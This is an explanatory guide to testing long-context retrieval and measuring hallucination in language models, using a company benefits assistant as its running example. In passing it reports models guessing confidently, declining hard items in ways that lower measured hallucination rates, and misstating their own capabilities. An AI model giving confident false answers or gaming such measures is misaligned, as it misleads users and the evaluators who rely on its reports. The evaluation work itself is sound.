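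Zhu and colleagues also trained small models with and without compression. One compressed model nearly matched its uncompressed counterpart on average, but at their worst positions the compressed model found 9.9% of the facts and the uncompressed model found 58.4%. The benefits company can guard against this by adding one to three tokens of padding before the manual in some trials. It would need far more than five trials per cell to measure the effect properly. Xu and colleagues used 256 prompts for each of eight positions when they repeated the experiment on GLM-5.3-Flash.

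For most companies, the test is more useful for catching configuration faults. The benefits company could rerun a reduced grid, with one trial per cell, whenever it changes the model, the software around it or the limit on input length. That takes 60 trials and about 5 million tokens. Sixty trials are too few to measure accuracy, but they are enough to reveal a serious fault. If half of the manual never reached the model, for example, the model would miss all five needles in that half.

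## Long-context tests that ask for more than finding one sentence

An employee's question often depends on several clauses of the manual, but a test with one planted sentence does not cover such questions. Researchers have therefore built harder tests, each of which adds a difficulty found in real documents.

### Several facts at once

RULER, a set of synthetic tests from 2024, often uses more than one needle. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tasks in RULER: eight kinds of needle search, one variable-tracking task, two tasks that involve picking out common words, and two sets of questions that require several facts.

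In a variable-tracking task, one line might set X1 to 12345, a line many pages later set X2 to X1, and another set X3 to X2. The model has to list every variable that equals 12345. A benefits manual has similar chains, where the page on grade C may refer the reader to grade B for the travel allowance, and the page on grade B may refer the reader to grade A.

Counting-Stars, another test that Belcak and colleagues used, requires a model to report all 32 marked numbers scattered through a text. In one version, the text includes some wrong numbers followed by corrections.

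Recent models do well when the facts are few and easy to tell apart from the rest of the text. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid two facts among unrelated sentences and asked questions that required both. They ran 100 trials at each text length. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length up to one million characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 93% and 100% at lengths up to 700,000 characters.

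### Questions that share no words with the text

In Kamradt's original test, about 91% of the words in the question also appear in the needle. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to about 7%. In one of its needles, a character called Yuki lives next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version of the question replaces Dresden with Saxony, the state that contains it.

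Modarressi and colleagues measured each model's base score on texts of up to 1,000 tokens, to check that it could make the connection at all. They defined a model's effective length as the longest text on which it kept at least 85% of that score. GPT-4o had a base score of 99.3% and a context window of 128,000 tokens, but its effective length was only 8,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten of the 12 models scored less than half of their base score.

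These models date from 2024 or earlier, but their results show that a standard needle score can be a poor guide to performance on harder long-context tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost perfect on the standard test but scored 29.8% on NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens.

NoLiMa also tests general knowledge. Hong, Troynikov and Huber calculated in *Context Rot* that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require outside facts, such as the location of a building. The benefits company needs a slightly different test, in which the model has to match "cycling gear" to "bicycle equipment".

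Banerjee and colleagues tested newer models on a version of NoLiMa that reached one million characters and required the model to cite the lines it used. In one variant, they planted a second sentence that supplied the fact linking the first to the question. Gemini-3-Flash cited each of the two sentences more than 99% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 65% of the time and the linking one 21%. A model may leave out the linking sentence because it already learned that fact in training, so a missing citation does not always mean it failed to find the sentence. In a benefits manual, however, the linking fact is often a company rule that the model could not have learned in training.

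### Near-identical items and chains of links

MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, uses a long conversation in which the user makes similar requests several times. The user might ask for a poem about penguins eight times, and the model might later have to reproduce the third. Every poem matches the description, so the model has to keep track of their order. An assistant faces a similar problem when a manual contains several versions of a rule.

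Scores on OpenAI's eight-needle version rose quickly in 2026. In March, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at one million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of 512,000 to one million tokens. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on texts in that same range of lengths. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, so the test has little room to show further improvement in the strongest models at that length.

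GraphWalks fills the context window with a list of links between randomly named nodes. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C and B→D. In the search task, the model might have to name every node exactly two steps from A, here only D. In the parents task, it might have to name every node that links directly to D, here only B.

The score, called F1, combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's listed nodes that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of the correct nodes that it listed:

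F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights, Anthropic gives these scores out of 100:

| Task and text length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Search, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 |
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |

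The comparison with GPT-5.5 is not exact. Anthropic reworded the search question because the original was unclear about whether to include nearer nodes, and it gave full marks for an empty answer when no node was correct. It took the GPT-5.5 scores from OpenAI's announcement.

Longer GraphWalks texts also contain larger graphs. Hong and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell whether a model struggles with the length of the text or with the larger search. Either could explain Mythos 5's drop from 91.1 to 79.4.

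### Distractors

In 2025, Hong and colleagues at Chroma tested 18 models, keeping the task the same and changing only the text around the needle. One question asked for the best writing advice the writer had received from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. The researchers added up to four distractors, which were sentences on the same topic that did not answer the question. The four distractors gave a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, a high-school classmate's advice, and advice the writer no longer believed.

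Even one distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and the differences grew with the length of the text. When unsure, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A test that counts only correct answers would give both failures the same score, although an employee could act on the wrong answer.

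The models also did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences, so scores on a haystack of random sentences may be higher than they would be on a real document. Chroma sells search software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models handle long inputs badly, but it published its code, and others can repeat the tests.

### Spread-out facts and warnings against invention

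Many companies tell their assistants not to make things up. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili measured the drawbacks of this instruction and the effect of having the facts in different parts of the text. They tested four low-cost models with different context windows: Gemini-2.5-flash (one million tokens), ChatGPT-5-mini (272,000), Claude-4.5-haiku (about 175,000) and Deepseek-v3.2-chat (128,000).

Each prompt contained part of their Balzac haystack and 30 questions. Ten asked for planted facts, ten for conclusions that followed from planted facts, and ten for things the text did not contain. In the first experiment, the researchers put the facts together in one paragraph and placed it at ten depths in texts of ten lengths. In the second, they filled each model's context window and spread ten facts through it in nine ways, such as evenly, mostly in the middle, or mostly at the two ends.

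They ran everything once with a standard prompt and once with an added warning to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the answer was missing. The warning also included the words "Don't make it up." A model judge graded all 26,160 answers. A person checked 60 of them and agreed with the judge on 59.

The table gives the share of planted facts that each model reported correctly when its context window was full. The last two columns show averages over the nine patterns.

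| Model | One paragraph | One paragraph, with warning | Scattered | Scattered, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 99% | 97% | 81% | 81% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 89% | 72% | 72% | 49% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 68% | 67% | 34% | 31% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 99% | 97% | 98% | 89% |

Scattering the facts halved Claude-4.5-haiku's score but barely affected Deepseek's. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the drop to the difficulty of tracking dispersed facts, but the position of the facts seems to matter at least as much. ChatGPT-5-mini found all ten facts when they were spread evenly through the text, and none when most of them were near the middle.

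That last result is less certain than it looks. The researchers calculated that such a difference would arise by chance about once in 100,000 cases, but they treated the ten answers as independent even though the model gave all 30 answers in one response. Each pattern also had only one run per prompt. In the run where it found nothing, ChatGPT-5-mini scored 100% on the questions with no answer in the text, so it may have replied "not mentioned" to everything, and a second run might have gone differently.

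The evidence on the warning is stronger for the single paragraph, because it covers ten depths. At full length, the warning lowered ChatGPT-5-mini's score by 17 points on planted facts and 20 points on conclusions, but raised its score on questions with no answer from 73% to 90%. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 86% on those questions with or without the warning.

The benefits company therefore can't assume that a warning is harmless or that it works. It should run its long-text questions with and without its own warning, and count the invented answers and the questions the assistant wrongly declines. If the assistant declines too often, staff will take their questions to the benefits office instead.

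### What makes a long search hard

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, varied the difficulty of a task while keeping the text at about 128,000 tokens. In their main task, the model has to search a list of random words for five in a row that are in alphabetical order. They also made decoys by swapping two neighbouring words in a sorted run. For example, "apple, cherry, lemon, orange, plum" would be a correct answer and "apple, lemon, cherry, orange, plum" would be a decoy.

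Each score in the table comes from 100 trials, with the models set to reason at length.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the sorted run | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| The same, with eight scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| The same, with the decoys near the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Find the longest sorted run | 23% | 12% | 2% |

The decoys did almost no harm when they were close to the answer, perhaps because the model could find the cluster and check it carefully. Scattered decoys did less harm in word lists from real documents, where they lowered Opus 4.6's score only from 61% to 49%. A benefits manual is full of such near-matches, such as waiting periods for dental, vision and life cover in separate chapters. Putting the waiting periods in one table might help the assistant as well as the staff.

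Finding every match can be harder for a model than finding any match, even when only one exists. In a simpler task about the letters in each word, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 93% to 59% when the question changed from "any" to "all", while GPT-5.4's fell by only two points. Answering "Which of my benefits have a waiting period?" requires finding every match, so the model has to keep looking after it finds the first one.

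The number of items to check also affects scores. When Jain and Velingker used shorter words, fitting 60,000 instead of 26,000 into the same number of tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%.

Raising the output limit from 16,000 tokens to 128,000 increased GPT-5.4's score on the original list from 62% to 92%. Across the models tested, most failures occurred because the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, so these scores depend on the output limit as well as on how well a model reads. A company that limits its assistant's reasoning to save money should use the same limit in its tests.

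### Whether needle scores predict real use

Banerjee and colleagues also tested models on questions that specialists had written about real research papers. Each prompt contained 11 papers and identified the right one by an author's surname or a few words of its title. On the 38 questions that had answers, five models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 out of 1. GPT-5 had been almost perfect on two planted facts, but that result did not predict its score of 0.61 here. Some of the gap probably comes from harder questions and stricter grading, and 38 questions give only a rough estimate.

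To separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the questions, Hong and colleagues asked each model 306 questions about long chat histories, giving it either the whole history, averaging 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, averaging 300. Every model did better with the short version. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, but the same comparison would work with any current model.

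In ProgramBench, the model receives a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write code that behaves the same way. Automatic tests that the model never sees then compare the two programs. Anthropic ran 166 of these tasks in one to five sessions, each with up to one million tokens of context. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, and Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88%. These tasks are closer to real work than finding a needle, but a model may fail because it programs poorly rather than because it lost a detail in a long context. The score would also be a poor guide to how well a system answers questions from a manual.

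### Whether the model needs the whole text

If long texts cause so many errors, the company might prefer to send the model only the relevant passages. Banerjee and colleagues found that a single search often misses some of those passages. They tested 50 questions about a collection of 609 news articles, and each question required two to four facts. The ten passages closest to the question included at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%.

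With those ten passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 48% and Gemini-3-Flash answered 44%. When the researchers supplied the full text of every relevant article along with 20 others, the scores rose to 86%, 82% and 78%. The second method had an advantage because it guaranteed that the evidence was in the prompt. The higher scores still show that the search step, the bottleneck in the paper's title, caused many of the errors.

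Belcak and colleagues saved each long text as files and let the model search them and open short extracts any number of times. When the record of its work grew too long, the model summarized it and continued from the summary. On seven sets of long-text tests, including RULER and the classic needle test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher with this method than when it received the whole text. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher. The estimated cost fell by a factor of at least four.

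Part of the largest gain may arise because Opus 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens and several of the tests use longer texts. That cannot explain the gains of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose window holds about 1.05 million tokens.

The two results are compatible. Banerjee and colleagues searched once, using the employee's question or its equivalent, and the model had to answer from the passages that search returned. In the other study, the model could read one passage, notice that it referred to another, and search again. For the benefits assistant, repeated searches may therefore be a better alternative to giving the model the whole manual than a single search for ten passages.

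Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks may still benefit from a long context. They did not test MRCR, GraphWalks or the sorted-word task. A model with their tools could solve the last two by writing a short program, but its score would then not measure how well it reads. A published long-context score is useful to the company only if the tested model received the text the same way the live assistant does.

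### Writing test items for the benefits manual

The company should start from questions that staff have asked and note what makes each one hard: several clauses, unfamiliar wording, similar rules elsewhere, or a request for a complete list. It can then write test items with the same difficulties. Suppose the manual contains these three clauses:

> Page 31: Dental cover begins 90 days after an employee's first day of work.
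>
> Page 112: The dental plan pays 50% of the cost of crowns, up to $1,500 per person in a calendar year.
>
> Page 367: Employees who transfer from a subsidiary keep credit for earlier service toward any waiting period.

The test question is "I moved over from our warehouse company on March 1, after four years there. What will the plan pay toward a $1,200 crown on April 10?" The correct answer is $600, because the employee's earlier service satisfies the 90-day waiting period and the plan's half of the bill is below the yearly limit. The question avoids the words "transfer", "subsidiary" and "waiting period", so the assistant can't find the exception by matching them.

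An assistant that read only page 112 would also answer $600, so the company should add a second question about someone who joined from an unrelated employer on the same day. That person's cover starts on May 30, so the plan pays nothing on April 10.

| Clauses the assistant used | Answer for the transferred employee | Answer for the new employee |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $600 | Nothing |
| Crowns only | $600 | $600 |
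| Crowns and the 90-day wait | Nothing | Nothing |

The assistant passes only if it gets both answers right. If it gets either wrong, the pair of answers suggests which clause it missed. Asking it to cite the pages adds a check and may improve the answers. In the NoLiMa-based tests by Banerjee and colleagues, asking for citations raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters.

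The company should run the pair in three ways. The first run puts only the three clauses in the prompt. The assistant should get both answers right, and if it does not, the length of the manual is not the problem. The second run uses the whole manual, and a failure there points to length or to similar rules elsewhere. The third run uses the live search step, and the company should also record which passages the search fetched. If the search finds each clause 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will fetch all three only 51% of the time (0.8³).

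Finally, the company can delete page 367 from a test copy of the manual and ask both questions again. The answer for the transferred employee should change to "nothing". If the assistant still answers $600, it did not get that answer from the exception.

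## Measuring hallucination rates and reading published ones

A company choosing a model for its assistant will probably look up published hallucination rates before running its own tests, and it will find very different figures for the same model. The table lists four rates for OpenAI's GPT-5. They come, in order, from TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, Vectara, Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), and *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

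| Published rate | What the model had to do | What the tester counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Summarize articles from Vectara's original set | Summaries with a hallucination |
| Over 10% | Summarize longer and harder articles from Vectara's newer set | Summaries with a hallucination |
| 9.6% | Answer questions in OpenAI's own test | False claims, as a share of all claims |
| 81% | Answer specialist questions from memory | Wrong answers, as a share of the questions it did not get right |

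Published hallucination rates can differ and all be correct, because a rate depends on the questions, the unit counted, the grader, whether the model has a source or a search tool, and how abstentions are counted. Counting responses instead of claims can change how large an improvement looks. According to Creative Collaboration, GPT-5 made 26% fewer false claims than GPT-4o and gave 44% fewer responses containing a major factual error.

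### Tests that supply a source

Vectara's leaderboard is the best-known ranking of models by hallucination rate. The company gives each model more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to law, and asks it to summarize each one. It instructs the model to use only the passage, infer nothing and keep the summary to a fifth of the original length. If the text is unusable, the model may decline with a fixed sentence. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

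Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate, so a model can lower its rate by declining difficult articles. Suppose a model hallucinates in 4% of its summaries of 900 easy articles and 60% of its summaries of 100 hard ones. Its rate is 96 in 1,000, or 9.6%. If it declined all the hard articles, the rate would fall to 4%. Vectara publishes each model's answer rate for this reason, and its main launch chart included only models that answered at least 95% of the time. This model could still decline 50 of the hard articles and meet that threshold, which would lower its rate to 6.9%.

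When the newer article set launched in late 2025, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. CodingFleet lists May 2026 rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models may do worse partly because they draw inferences, which the prompt forbids. The benefits company wants its assistant to infer that cover starting 90 days after March 1 begins on May 30, so this ranking is an imperfect guide to its needs. The detector, which Vectara also sells, has limitations too. Tamber and colleagues found that FaithJudge agreed with human judgments notably more often than existing automated methods did.

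FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in December 2024, penalizes evasive answers. Each of its 1,719 tasks consists of a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction to rely only on the document. Model judges first fail any response that does not adequately address the request, however well the document supports it. If an employee asks when dental cover starts, "The manual describes the company's dental benefits" is faithful but fails this check. The judges then decide whether the document supports everything in the response. Google averaged the verdicts of three judges from different companies to reduce the effect of any judge favouring models from its own family.

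The best model at launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. Google later combined a grounding test with closed-book, search and image questions in the broader FACTS Leaderboard. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that even the best models were wrong about a third of the time. That figure covers the whole leaderboard, so it can't be compared with the 83.6%.

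Both tests assume that the document is sound. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues at Salesforce dropped that assumption in *FaithEval*, a 2024 set of about 4,900 questions whose sources have one of three defects. In the benefits manual, they would look like this:

| Defect in the source | Example | Faithful response |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | No page mentions adult braces | The manual does not answer this |
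| Contradictory | One page gives a 60-day wait and another gives 90 | The manual gives two different figures |
| Contrary to fact | The manual has the phone line closing at 5 p.m., but it closes at 8 p.m. | 5 p.m. |

FaithEval found that many of the leading models of 2024 struggled to stay faithful to sources that contradict accepted facts, and that larger models were not necessarily more faithful. A company can easily build a similar test by changing a fact in a copy of its own manual, such as the waiting period for dental coverage from 90 days to 45. An assistant that still answers "90 days" is drawing on something other than the text it received.

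### Closed-book tests

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, consists of 4,326 short questions that each have one undisputed answer. A grader marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, which cut the set to 1,000 questions after removing duplicates and unreliable answers. Anthropic used this version in April 2026, alongside an internal set of difficult questions called 100Q-Hard. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had the highest accuracy on 100Q-Hard of the five models tested. It still answered only 60.1% of the questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong.

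AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had a GPT-5 agent write them from authoritative sources. The agent rewrote ambiguous questions and discarded those that depended on a particular document, such as a question about when the Python documentation was last modified. It also tested the questions on leading models to keep the set difficult, so the resulting hallucination rates are much higher than they would be for everyday questions.

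The model being tested gets no documents or search tool, and its prompt includes the instruction that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the replies into four grades. For example, the correct answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "25" is graded partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that it isn't certain of the answer counts as not attempted.

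With *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, Jackson and colleagues calculate three figures:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The index gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention or a partial answer. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes correct answers. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and got 81% of the remaining 61% wrong, so its hallucination rate was 81%, although it answered about 49% of all the questions wrong.

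Scores have since risen sharply. In the latest version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the gain since 2025 is larger than it looks. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, is third at 8%.

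Fable 5.2's two scores imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The table compares it with a hypothetical small model that declines to answer almost every question.

| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (approximate) | Invented small model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 5 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 8 |
| Partial or abstained | 9 | 87 |
| Omniscience Index | 67 | −3 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 8% |

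The small model has a much lower hallucination rate, but more than half of the answers it gives are wrong. The rate can also rise when a model learns something. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to four of the nine questions in its third row, it would make no new errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/17 (71%). Similarly, *Behold Mythos!* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first on both accuracy and the index but 15th on hallucination rate.

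### When guessing pays

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others.

| Strategy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess when unsure | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 40 |
| Abstain when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would prefer the first strategy, although it produces 30 false answers. Under plain accuracy, a guess with a probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing pays whenever *q* is above zero. If a wrong answer costs one point, a guess earns:

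*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when *q*, the probability that the guess is right, is above 50%. More generally, with a penalty of *k* points, *q* must be greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 33% for a half-point penalty, 75% for three points and 90% for nine.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI made this the centre of their argument in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). They first explain why models make factual errors. A model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns, and the fact may appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model with only its initial training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

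Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is uncertain, but "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that common grading discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed gave "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Developers who tune and select models on such benchmarks will end up with models that guess, as students do in an exam with no penalty for errors. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, at 24% to 22%. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on about half of them.

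"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding a few hallucination tests would not help much as long as the main benchmarks still reward guessing. It proposes that those benchmarks penalize errors and state a confidence threshold in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident because a mistake loses three points. Some graders have moved in this direction. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' general index of model ability gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to avoiding hallucination.

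The most serious objection is that a penalty helps only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. AA-Omniscience already tells models to admit when they don't know, yet only three of the 36 models in the original test had an index above zero. That fits the claim that training has taught models to guess habitually, but it would also happen if the models overestimated what they knew. Changing the scoring would give developers a reason to work on either problem, but it wouldn't solve either one.

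The size of the penalty is also a matter of judgment. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0.

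Sorting replies into attempts and abstentions also loses information about doubt. One reply in the grading instructions expresses uncertainty about which of two named philosophers originated a thought experiment. It counts as not attempted, even though one of the two is the right answer and a person could make good use of the reply. Developers also train their models to search the web, so a closed-book score may be a poor guide to a product that looks things up. Jackson and colleagues respond that a model needs some knowledge of a subject to search it well and to recognize when to search.

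Models with similar net scores can differ in how often they answer wrongly, as Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.1 show. Anthropic reports a score of 0.57 (equivalent to 57 on the index's scale) on the public part of AA-Omniscience. That is slightly below Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model tested. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. The scoring gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so the extra ones roughly cancelled out.

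Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does. If the benefits company thinks one wrong answer about cover does as much harm as three correct answers do good, it should prefer the older model's behaviour. It also can't compare the 57 with Fable 5.2's 67, because the two models answered different sets of questions. The public part contained about 600 questions, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly four to seven points.

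### Errors that users reported

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that is closer to typical chatbot use than summaries or quiz questions are. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details, and had newer models respond to them. OpenAI reports the share of responses with any factual error and the share that repeat the error the user flagged.

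A model's overall rate of factual errors and its rate of repeating flagged errors can change independently. Suppose an earlier assistant wrongly told an employee that the dental wait was 30 days. A new version that correctly gives 90 days but invents cover for braces avoids the flagged error but still makes a factual error. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged ones. The improvement was largest at the fastest settings, where the models reason least.

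OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the rates don't represent rates in production. The selection may also make new models look better than they are, because some errors are due to chance and a new model that is no better overall will avoid many of the ones its predecessor happened to make. Users can also flag only the errors they notice. For example, an employee who believes a wrong answer about braces won't report it until the bill arrives, and may never report it.

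The benefits company could build the same kind of test from complaints to its benefits office. The test would be good for checking that old mistakes don't return, but the 3% base rate has to come from a random sample of live answers.

### The changing Astra figures

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The announcement included results on an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which lower scores are better. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the announcement page to trace how the figures changed.

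| Version of the page | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the first and last versions and about a fifth in the middle one. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson also said the company had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was also unsurprised by late changes, but wanted companies to disclose what had changed about the test. Noise of a few points matters little for a score of 80%, but it could be as large as a rate of 4.2%.

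Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the system card gives almost no details about this benchmark and omits the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a margin of error. If the test had 500 items, a 4.2% rate would mean 21 failures and a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8% to 6.3%. With 5,000 items, the interval would be about 3.7% to 4.8%.

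It is also unclear what the benchmark counts. The announcement lists it under alignment and elsewhere describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. That matches the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%, so the benchmark may measure false claims such as having a tool that the model lacks. If so, the figure has little to do with errors about the world and is not the result of the flagged-conversation test.

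### What to ask of a published rate

- **What counts as a hallucination?** It could be a statement that the source doesn't support, a false statement about the world, or a false statement by the model about itself.
- **Where did the questions come from?** Testers often select questions that earlier models got wrong, which raises the rate and may favour newer models.
- **What is the rate a share of?** The denominator may be claims, responses, attempted questions, or only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.
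- **What happened to abstentions?** Look for the number of refusals and partial answers, and for the penalty for a wrong answer.
- **Did the model have a document or a search tool?** A closed-book rate does not carry over to an assistant that reads a manual.
- **Who or what graded the answers?** An automatic grader needs its own error rates, measured against human labels.
- **Which system took the test?** The version, the prompt and the amount of reasoning all matter. So does any backup model: *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its general index on Fable 5.
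- **How many items were there, and what is the margin of error?** A difference of two points means little on a few hundred questions.
- **Has the figure changed since publication?** If it has, look for an explanation of what the tester did differently.

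## Detecting hallucinations one answer at a time

Detectors score how likely a single answer, or part of one, is to be hallucinated. They differ most in the access they need. A company that pays to use someone else's model receives the text and often the probabilities of the tokens. It usually can't get the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read all three.

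| What the detector needs | How it works | Extra model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | Ask the model how sure it is | None or one |
| Only the text | Compare repeated answers | Often ten or more |
| Token probabilities | Look for signs of doubt in the probabilities | None or one |
| Activations of the model that wrote the answer | Run a small classifier on them | None |
| Activations of a second model | Have that model process the finished answer | One, which writes no text |
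| Outside evidence | Search for each claim and judge the results | Several per claim |

Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to detect hallucinations is to add a line to the prompt asking the model for its confidence, from 0% to 100%. This number is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right.

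Small models are poor at stating how confident they should be in an answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models vary. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and scored them by the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so a wrong answer given with 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.81, and one given with 60% confidence receives 0.36. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated form of random guessing. Two models beat the human tester. Newer models were not always better than older ones.

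A model's confidence can be least accurate on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled 10% of them. The design probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting problems with high estimates also favors overestimates.

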